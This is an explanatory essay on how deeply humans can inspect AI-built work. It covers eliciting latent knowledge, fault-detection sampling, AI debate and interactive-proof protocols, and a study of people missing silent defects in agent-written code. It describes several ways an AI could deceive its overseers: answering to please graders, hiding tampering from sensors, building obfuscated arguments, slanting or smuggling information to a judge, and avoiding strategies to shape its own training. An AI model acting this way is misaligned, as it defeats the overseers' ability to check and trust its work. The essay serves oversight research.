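# How deeply humans can inspect systems built by AI

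## What an inspection checks and what limits its depth

AI systems now write software, mathematical proofs and research reports that people have to accept or reject, and they may come to run supply chains and whole organisations. People can judge this work by its results, such as whether the program passes its tests, the warehouse costs less to run or the forecasts come true. They can also read the code, the steps of the proof or the reasons behind the warehouse's orders. Inspection here means examining the inside of finished work, not only its measured results, to find out whether something is wrong with it.

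Standards bodies use the word "inspection" more broadly. The US standards institute NIST follows an international standard in its lexicon entry *inspection*. NIST counts any examination of an item that leads to a judgement on whether the item meets its requirements, even if the examination relies on instrument readings. The narrower sense is more useful for AI-built work, because someone who only reads instruments learns only what the instruments measure.

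### Why open up work whose results look good

Results cover only what somebody thought to measure and was able to measure, so good results are not enough reason to skip inspection, even though it takes up skilled people's time. *Inaccessible Information* (2020), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, put this worry in the form that people who work on AI safety still discuss. Christiano calls a fact accessible if someone can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible facts, or if a model that has learned from checkable facts supplies it correctly as a by-product. For instance, a model that predicts tomorrow might also turn out to predict next month. All other facts are inaccessible. What a bank statement shows is easier to check than how much money is really in the account. Similarly, anyone can wait and see whether a machine breaks tomorrow, but damage deep in a component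 may stay hidden.

An AI system may need a hidden fact to predict an observable one, yet give people no way to learn the hidden fact. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates this with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions. The network accurately predicts the planets' paths for many days ahead, but nobody in that world has learned any mechanics.

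To illustrate the damage, Christiano describes a company that makes all its decisions using quick experiments on metrics that are easy to check. It would use up everything it could not measure, but its metrics would look fine until its code became unmaintainable, its customers' goodwill ran out, its research stalled, and regulators eventually began to scrutinize it.

Asking the AI system itself does not obviously help. Trainers who want honest answers about inaccessible facts cannot grade those answers against the truth. They can only grade whether answers are correct where somebody can check, and plausible and consistent elsewhere. Christiano points out that a simple strategy, which he calls the instrumental policy, does well under any such grading. For each question, the system predicts which answer the checker will grade highest and gives that answer. Where the checker knows the truth,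 the highest-graded answer is normally the true one, so the policy looks honest wherever anyone can test it. Elsewhere it produces answers that merely look right to the checker. Training might even favour this policy, because an honest system needs extra machinery to translate what it has worked out into terms people understand, while the instrumental policy only has to replace the original question with the question of which answer will be graded highest.

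This argument is informal, with no experiment behind it, and Christiano gives reasons why it might fail. A system that works out the truth and then works out what to say does more computing than one that simply reports the truth, so a training process that rewards using less computation might favour honesty. Christiano did not see how to exploit that without making the system less capable. Even someone who doubts that training produces such policies can draw a practical conclusion from the argument. An explanation that an AI system supplies with its work is another output, like a test score, so an inspector needs an independent way to check it.

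Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the worry into a defined research problem. Their example is the SmartVault, a building in which an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge which of the predicted pictures look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, leaving the picture looking just as good. Yet the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not predict the picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable training answers only for simple cases, and two different reporters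 fit those cases equally well: a "direct translator", which puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but decline to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. ARC, the research centre that published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

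The gap was still open more than four years later. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based on interviews with 25 experts, found that developers had begun to use simple methods of reading a model's internal state in some products, but that more advanced methods were not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical use. People looking for faults in AI-built work therefore cannot rely on reading the internal state of the system that built it, and have to inspect the work itself.

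### Coverage, depth and two different limits

An inspector with limited hours must choose how many items to inspect and how closely to inspect each one. Coverage is the share of items inspected. Depth is how far an inspection goes into one item, from summary to design to every working detail. A reviewer who reads the summaries of all 200 code changes in a month has full coverage but very little depth, while one who traces every line of four changes has a lot of depth but only 2% coverage. A separate measure, the recognition rate, is the chance that an inspector who examines a faulty item sees that it is faulty.

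Deeper inspection usually helps recognition, but only as far as the inspector understands what is there. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, list what someone overseeing a system generally has to understand: its inputs and outputs, its design and components, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. The last two are hard to learn from a summary, and can also be hard to learn from the full text if the reader looks at one part at a time.

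People can fall short of full inspection for two reasons. One is the volume limit, where they could understand each part but don't have time to read them all. For example, a qualified inspector can read the X-ray image of any weld in a pipeline, but if there are 20,000 welds and each image takes five minutes, reading them all takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. Hiring four more inspectors or sampling the welds sensibly would solve this.

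The difficulty limit is the point at which people could not understand the work even with ample time. Ordinary software engineering gets close to it. Manheim and Homewood observe that when a language model changes the code of a complex system, the effects are very often unclear even to the people actively developing that system. They are discussing supervision in real time, so part of the trouble is haste, and an engineer with more time would understand some changes that a busy one approves without understanding. But if nobody understands how the parts of an old system interact, more time may not be enough.

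Christiano described a purer case in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that no human can follow. The people in charge can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse it. If they always refuse in such cases, they permanently give up a large range of things the system could do for them. Adding more reviewers with the same training would leave them with the same choice.

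Manheim and Homewood make a corresponding distinction between two reasons human reviewers miss mistakes. Some reviewers are merely fallible, which further review makes up for, while others lack the understanding needed to find that type of failure, so further review doesn't help. The two can look the same from outside, since both result in a signed approval and a missed fault. One way to tell them apart is to give reviewers more time. They will catch more faults if the obstacle was the volume of material, but not if it was the difficulty.

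### The chance of finding a fault

The relation between these quantities is simple enough to write down. Suppose that a share p of all items is faulty and that an inspector picks items at random. A picked item is faulty with probability p, and the inspector recognises a faulty item with probability q, the recognition rate. One inspection therefore turns up a fault with probability pq and turns up nothing with probability 1 − pq. If the inspections are independent, the chance that n of them all turn up nothing is (1 − pq)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is what remains:

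1 − (1 − pq)^n

Suppose 5% of the items are faulty. An inspector who recognises every fault (q = 1) has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault in 45 inspections. An inspector who recognises 40% of them (q = 0.4) has about a 60% chance in 45 inspections and needs 114 to reach 90%. An inspector who recognises none (q = 0) will find nothing even after inspecting the entire stock.

Border inspectors use this formula to look for pests in shipments of fruit or timber. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), a standard issued under the treaty on plant pests, gives the formula with tables of sample sizes and calls the recognition rate "efficacy of detection". To be 95% sure of detecting pests in a large shipment with 5% of units infested, inspectors must sample 59 units if efficacy is perfect and 598 if it is 10%. The standard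 warns against assuming perfect efficacy, because some pests are hard to see, inspectors make errors, and a plant can be infected without showing symptoms. Such an infection is the biological counterpart of a silent defect, a fault that passes the available tests and gives no outward sign.

The same split applies to nuclear inspections, where somebody may be hiding the fault on purpose. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts assess the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections for items from which someone has removed nuclear material. The chance of detection depends on the probability that inspectors pick a defective item (the "selection probability") and the probability that their measurement reveals the defect (the "identification probability"). Picking items at random prevents someone from hiding the defect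 in an item they know inspectors will skip, but it doesn't help inspectors detect a defect that their measurement can't reveal.

The formula does not include the size of the stock. If 5% of units are again infested and inspectors detect every infested unit they sample, the plant-health tables give 44 samples for a 90% chance of finding an infestation in a shipment of 1,000 units, and 45 samples, or about 0.02% of the units, in a shipment of 200,000. So the volume limit is less severe than it looks if the aim is to learn whether faults are common.

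When faults are rare, inspectors have to examine nearly all of a system to be likely to find them. If one unit in 1,000 is infested, they have to examine 900 for a 90% chance of finding it. A single critical flaw in a large program much more closely resembles that one unit than a general infestation. Inspectors can also miss faults when they examine everything. *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012), a summary for people who monitor animal disease, gives the chance of detection in that case as 1 − (1 − q)^d, where q is the chance of detecting the fault when examining a faulty item and d is the number of faulty items. With one faulty item, the chance is q.

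A related formula from Sergeant gives the probability that a batch is free of faults after a clean report. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the batch is free of faults or that 5% of it is faulty, and then 45 inspections find nothing. This probability rises from 50% to about 91% if q = 1, and to about 71% if q = 0.4. It stays at 50% if q = 0, because that inspector would have given a clean report either way. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, note that proving absolutely that a herd or country is free of an infection would require testing every animal with a perfect test, and that neither the perfect test nor the complete testing exists.

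The formula leaves out false alarms. Sergeant's version assumes that a healthy animal never tests positive. Meletis and colleagues explain that this is usually reasonable when an infection is absent or rare, since vets follow up every positive result until it is resolved. A person reviewing AI-written code has no such guarantee and may spend hours on suspicions that prove false. The formula also assumes random sampling. Inspectors who know where problems are likely can do better by checking those places first, and the International Plant Protection Convention accepts this when the only aim is to find a particular pest. However, the result then no longer supports any statement of probability about the rest of the shipment, and the inspectors must already have an idea of what they are looking for.

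### Why an average recognition rate misleads

So far q has been one number, but an inspector may be good at recognising some kinds of fault and unable to recognise others. Suppose that half the faults are of kinds that inspectors recognise 80% of the time, and the other half are of kinds that they never recognise. The average is 40%, as in the worked example, so the formula still gives about a 60% chance of finding at least one fault in 45 inspections and about a 90% chance in 114. But all the faults they find will be from the first half, even if they inspect every item.

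The difference becomes clearer with repeated inspection. The table gives the expected share of all faults that inspectors have found after several complete passes, assuming the passes are independent.

| Complete passes | Every fault has q = 0.4 | Half have q = 0.8, half have q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 99% | just under 50% |

Nobody could tell the two situations apart after one pass. More passes are worthwhile in the first, where ten find nearly everything, but in the second, passes three through ten together add less than two percentage points.

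The records would also overstate the improvement. Suppose 1,000 items contain 50 faults, 25 of each sort. The first pass finds 20, which engineers repair, and the second finds 4. The number of faults found has dropped by 80%, but the number present before each pass has dropped only from 50 to 30. The average recognition rate has fallen from 40% to about 13%, though the inspectors are as good as before, because the first pass removed faults they can see and left the others. A training process that rewards an AI system for passing inspection could filter faults in the same way on a far larger scale, which connects this arithmetic to Christiano's argument.

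Comparing two inspectors' findings does not reveal the missing half of the faults. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on separate occasions and counting how many turn up twice, and the same calculation can be applied to faults. In the example, two independent inspectors would each find about 20 faults in the original stock, with about 16 in common. The standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 16, or 25, but there are actually 50. The calculation assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that this assumption can bias the result in arbitrary ways when it is false. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) cites earlier work suggesting that no reliable estimate of the total is possible under such conditions.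 It proposes estimating only the part of the population whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold. For an inspector, that would be the number of reasonably visible faults, which is useful to know but leaves out the less visible faults that cause the worry.

More inspections can make up for a low recognition rate but not for a rate of zero, so the depth of human inspection depends on which kinds of fault people can recognise at all. Measured recognition rates and audits of what staff understand about their own systems can help to show how deep people get on their own. Two further questions are whether AI assistants, systems that find, select or explain things for a human inspector, can take people deeper without people having to trust them, and whether several separate AI systems find what a single one would miss.

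## Theory: what a weak checker can verify with help from untrusted machines

A checker can use a machine's help without trusting the machine, provided the checker can verify what it supplies. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the school method. Suppose an untrusted machine returns a table C as their product. The checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. The two results always agree if C is correct and disagree at least half the time if C is wrong anywhere, so twenty checks with fresh random columns will pass a wrong table less than once in a million times.

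*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites this test, Freivalds' check, as one with a known chance of exposing an error whatever the machine answers. The guarantee holds even if the machine puts its error where people are least likely to look, as long as it cannot predict the random columns.

An interactive proof extends the idea to a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is valid (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). The protocol must be complete, so that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement, and sound, so that the verifier rarely or never accepts a false one, whatever the prover does. Verifiers usually get soundness by asking questions that the prover cannot predict.

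Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Here "efficient" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory is polynomial, so it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The theorem implies that if a computer with reasonable memory could eventually answer a question, a powerful enough prover can convince an efficient verifier of the right answer, even if the computation would take the verifier far too long.

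The theorem IP = PSPACE applies only to computations with a complete mathematical description. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a contract drafted by a language model. Deciding whether a clause does what the client wants takes human judgment. A protocol can consult that judgment, but nobody can write down how it works. Computer scientists call something that can be consulted but not described a black box or an oracle, and IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary black box. One remedy is to add a second machine that is rewarded for exposing the first machine's false claims.

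### Debate between two machines

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
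5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to maximise its chance of winning.

In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not a full list of arguments about beaches and temperatures.

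The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question when the judge is human, but they worked out what happens if the judge is a reliable, efficient procedure and both debaters play perfectly. A judge working alone can settle only easy questions. A judge that checks one system's answer can also settle hard questions whose answers have a short justification. Each further turn in the debate lets the judge settle more questions, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. One prover is already enough for this when the computation is fully specified, but the debate result still holds when the computation consults a black box such as human judgment, as Chen and colleagues point out.

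The board game Go shows why this is plausible. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move was the best one, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

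### One human check for 1,048,576 steps

Suppose Alice and Bob each run the same warehouse simulation, which has 1,048,576 steps. Each step applies one order or delivery to the stock list. Alice reports a final stock list, and Bob says it is wrong. A person who needed ten seconds per step would take about 2,900 hours to check the whole run.

Irving and colleagues describe a much faster way. Everyone agrees on the opening stock. Alice must state the stock at the midpoint, after step 524,288. Bob then says which half of the run contains the error. He picks the second half if he accepts Alice's figure and the first half if he rejects it. Alice states the stock at the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on.

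| Halvings so far | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 19 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, and a person checks whether that order or delivery turns the stock list before it into the one after it.

If Alice's final list is wrong, Bob will catch her. At first, the disputed stretch begins with a correct list and ends with a wrong one. Bob picks the second half if her midpoint is correct and the first half if it is wrong, so each stretch he picks also begins with a correct list and ends with a wrong one. This holds for the last remaining step too, so it fails the check. If Alice's final list is correct, she can give correct midpoints throughout, and the last step will pass whichever halves Bob picks.

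An inspector sampling steps at random would have to examine about 944,000 of them for a 90% chance of finding a single bad one. Debate spares the human judge nearly all that work because Bob leads the judge to the fault. But Bob has to find it first, here by running the whole simulation himself, so both machines do the full computation.

The method also assumes that each step has only one correct result. If deliveries could be late at random, a dishonest Alice could pick a long series of outcomes that favor her, each believable but extremely unlikely together. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later addressed it with a protocol in which both debaters contribute to each random number, so neither controls it.

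### How much of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's burden by the number of bits (single zeros or ones) the judge has to read. In a computation with 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the 20-bit address of one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which total 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, so doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

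They also proved, more broadly, that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can settle any problem that debate can settle efficiently, and essentially no others. For an input of a million bits, they put the requirement at around 20. This number can't be reduced much, because a judge needs at least log₂ n bits for any question whose answer can depend on all n bits of the input.

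These theorems would nearly remove the volume limit. But they measure the checker's work in bits rather than minutes of thought, and checking one logic gate is far easier than judging one clause of a contract. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether the result holds with realistic debaters and whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

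### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Unlimited computing power matters because Bob has to know which half is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters in their trials with people could often make a false argument whose error their opponents could not find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and a quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose Alice claims that it has no factors. In a slightly tidied version of their example, she divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without making progress towards factoring the number.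 If he guesses, Alice splits the chosen range again. After 20 splits the full argument would have 1,048,576 branches, as many as the warehouse simulation had steps, and Bob would have about one chance in a million of guessing his way to the false one.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, since Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist. They worried more about a general recipe. To defend a false answer F, a dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which. The same recipe works on each claim, to any depth. They built such arguments, which were hard to tell from honest ones, for all the physics questions they were studying.

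When a critic says that a long argument must have a flaw somewhere but can't point to it, the judge can't always reject the argument or always accept it, because the argument may be sound or unsound. Checking a few steps is unlikely to reveal which, since nearly every step of the unsound argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because only many errors together could overturn its conclusion. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in reasonable time, a case that a layperson could check step by step.

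### Three ways around the problem

The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid hidden flaws by making Alice write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step, and the judge rules on it. Bob can find a bad step by going through them all, which takes at most polynomial time. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. One of the main theorems has a machine-checked proof.

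That number can still be large. People judge inconsistently, so one version has the judge estimate how often people would say yes at the disputed step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the number of samples this takes as 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150 times a number K that measures how strongly the final answer reacts to small shifts in human judgment. With K = 1, that is more than 19 million judgments. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer. Writing out the full argument is harder to avoid. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

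Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, still splits the claim into subclaims but changes Bob's job. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of being true instead of picking out a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one, and Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was in the direction she named. Suppose one of Alice's 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

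Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice whose argument needs all 100 subclaims to be true. The protocol therefore works only for what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A true claim that has only unstable arguments may fail, but a false claim loses on average whether or not its argument is stable. In code review, the stability requirement would push Alice to supply enough overlapping tests that no single one is decisive. An earlier version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors.

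*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with simpler rules. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from her two thirds catches her at least a quarter of the time. Here ρ = 4. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

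The savings multiply when arguments have several levels. With three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, a full argument ends in 970,299 items. If ρ = 4 throughout, one run of the protocol has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 runs, each using at most one human judgment, catch it with 95% probability. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

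This makes it hard to check for a single critical flaw. The claim that none of a program's 10,000 functions has a security hole depends on every function, so ρ is 10,000 and random checks save no work compared with reading them all. For such claims, the judge needs an opponent who can find the hole.

### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate also needs at least one side to be honest and able to keep up with the other. Chen and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, and an inspector whose debaters are two copies of the same untrusted system might agree. Training is supposed to make the debaters honest, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume that they explore all the strategies that would earn high rewards. A system could prevent training from reinforcing some of these strategies by deliberately avoiding them.

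Chen and colleagues studied when a single untrusted prover is enough. It isn't enough for every computation that consults a black box, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Their protocol works for robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. The prover lists the human answers it relied on and proves by conventional means that they lead to the stated result. The verifier then puts a random sample of the same questions to real people. If the computation tolerates 5% wrong answers, a false result requires more than 5% of the listed answers to be wrong, and 59 random checks will find at least one wrong answer with 95% probability. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for black boxes with a strong algebraic structure, such as suitably encoded databases, but human judgment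 has no known structure of that kind.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents another protocol, which relies on the prover being software. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The prover cannot adjust its answers to fit together, because in each run it has seen only one of the questions. Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that would consult the black box between 256 and about 67 million times. The verifier needed to consult it a median of about 76 times, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The black box was a digit-recognition program, not a person, and the computations were robust by design. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind.

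### Two provers in separate rooms

Detectives question suspects separately so that neither can fit their story to the other's answers. A weak verifier benefits from questioning two provers separately for the same reason, even if both are dishonest and agreed on a strategy beforehand.

Suppose two provers claim they can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The verifier picks a border at random and asks one prover for the colours of the regions on either side. It asks the other prover for the colour of just one of those two regions, also picked at random. The verifier accepts if the neighbours have different colours and the provers agree on the region they were both asked about.

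If no valid colouring exists, the provers will eventually fail. The verifier asks one prover about a single region without revealing which border it is checking, so that prover's answers amount to a fixed colouring of the whole map. Some border in that colouring must have the same colour on both sides. When the verifier picks that border, the other prover must give two different colours to pass, so it contradicts its partner about at least one of the regions. The verifier asks the first prover about that region at least half the time. On a map with m borders, each round therefore catches the provers with probability at least 1/(2m), and repeating the test raises the overall chance.

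If the provers can communicate, they can agree on two different colours for whichever border comes up. The checker then has no chance of catching them, however many rounds it runs. A single prover who hears both questions can do the same.

For a small map, one prover could hand over the colouring. Using separated provers helps when the colouring is too large for anyone to send or read. The general theorem is MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for interactive proofs with several separated provers. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that may be exponentially long. It includes everything in PSPACE and, most theorists believe, much more. On an exponentially large map, random checks of single borders would almost certainly miss an isolated error, so the real protocols encode the solution so that any error spreads over a large part of it. The theorem depends on the provers being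 unable to communicate once questioning begins. If they can communicate, they are no more useful than one prover, and the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE.

Separated copies can strengthen debate too. Barnes and Christiano save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't choose a convenient meaning for its earlier words. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends the problems debate can verify from PSPACE to NEXP.

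It is less clear how much of this carries over to work that people have to judge. Guan and colleagues note that MIP = NEXP, like IP = PSPACE, fails when computations can consult an arbitrary black box. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could improve prover-estimator debate. Finding out whether actual AI systems stay separate when their operators intend them to requires measurement.

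### What a real inspection would need

All these protocols start from a precise claim. "This conference schedule has no conflicts" is precise if the organiser has fixed records of speakers and rooms, but "Nothing is wrong with this program" becomes precise only once someone specifies what the program should do. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem even with physics questions, which sometimes had more than one reasonable reading, so they added a person whose only job was to say what each question meant. For a supply chain, the hard part may be deciding what counts as a fault. If the claim is badly chosen, a debate can judge it correctly and still leave the intended question unanswered.

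The argument for the claim must also break into steps that a person can judge, though the person need not understand the whole argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and therefore the free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Debate might therefore take people past the difficulty limit in some cases, including Christiano's particle accelerator if the physics behind it can be laid out in this way. It would not help if the AI system recommended the design because of patterns it had learned from millions of examples and could not turn into an argument. Irving and colleagues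 acknowledge that people, too, routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise.

Finally, the person has to judge the last step correctly, and high average accuracy is not enough. In the warehouse debate, a dishonest Alice chooses where her stock list first becomes false. If people never recognise some kind of bad step, she can put the error there, and the judge will approve it even after Bob leads them to it. Irving and colleagues worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems right. Irving has since described systematic human error as a weak point for debate and summed up the theory's requirement as "not too many errors in unknown places".

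Human error also leads to false alarms. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer who accepts a claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Adding checks makes the reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but gives a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. With 59 checks and a 1% chance of wrongly failing each one, the reviewer accepts a true claim only about 55% of the time. To accept true claims 95% of the time, the reviewer can wrongly fail no more than about one check in 1,150.

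Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can outperform one large check that takes the same total effort, if each small check is sufficiently easier to do reliably. In their worked example, five random checks of a matrix product meet error targets that direct multiplication misses. They assumed the figures for mental effort in that example and used language models in place of people in their simulations, so people's reliability at such checks still needs to be measured.

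Holland and colleagues point out that many different sets of accurate statements can win the same debate, so even when the claim is precise and the verdict is correct, a debater can choose statements that serve another purpose. For example, an AI purchasing system defending the true claim that last month's orders stayed within budget could cite only orders that show one supplier in a good light. The manager would reach the right verdict but get a slanted view of the suppliers.

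Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this in doubly-efficient debate. That protocol tolerates small inaccuracies in the probabilities a debater reports. A debater can use this tolerance to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, with little effect on the debater's chance of winning. Holland and colleagues propose checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds. The check gives the judge more work and limits only the form of slant they modelled.

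## Experiments on people checking AI-written work themselves

Debate and interactive proof protocols usually end with a person judging a small piece of work, so they depend on how often people notice faults in what they are shown. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this for code written by an AI agent.

Thirty-six people each worked through six short Python tasks. In each task, they had a coding agent write one function, ran automatic checks that they had been told covered only basic functionality, and submitted the function once it passed and they were satisfied with it. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They did not know that the researchers had decided in advance what the agent would produce. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect that passed the checks, and two had a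 defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem.

One function added up members' charges and refunds. Its faulty version silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance wouldn't have been zero. Nine of the 12 people who received this version fixed it. Another function merged overlapping class times, and its faulty version also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Only one person in 12 fixed that error.

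Across all the tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The average hides a range from 8% to 75%, and the low end matters most to an inspector. If each reviewer has a one in 12 chance of catching a fault, ten independent reviewers will all miss it about 42% of the time. (A rate based on 12 people is of course very rough.)

### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues went through logs and messages to see how far each person got with each silent defect. Before the second round, they showed participants the results of their first three tasks.

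| What participants did | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect (by this or another route) | 10 | 18 |

Almost no one accepted the code without checking it. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five cases people tested for a sensible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five they produced output that showed the defect but didn't understand what it meant. A debate judge could make the same mistake, although a debater would also explain what was wrong.

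The same people fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Practice may explain some of this, but such fast improvement suggests that many of the first-round misses came from not looking in the right place, rather than from being unable to understand the code. They also did not have too much to read. So people can inspect much less than the volume and difficulty limits allow, simply because they see no reason to look harder.

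Participants were almost as confident when they failed to fix a defect as when they fixed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones. A manager who rechecked only the work that reviewers felt unsure about would therefore find few of the missed defects. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but mainly for comparing the same person's work on different tasks.

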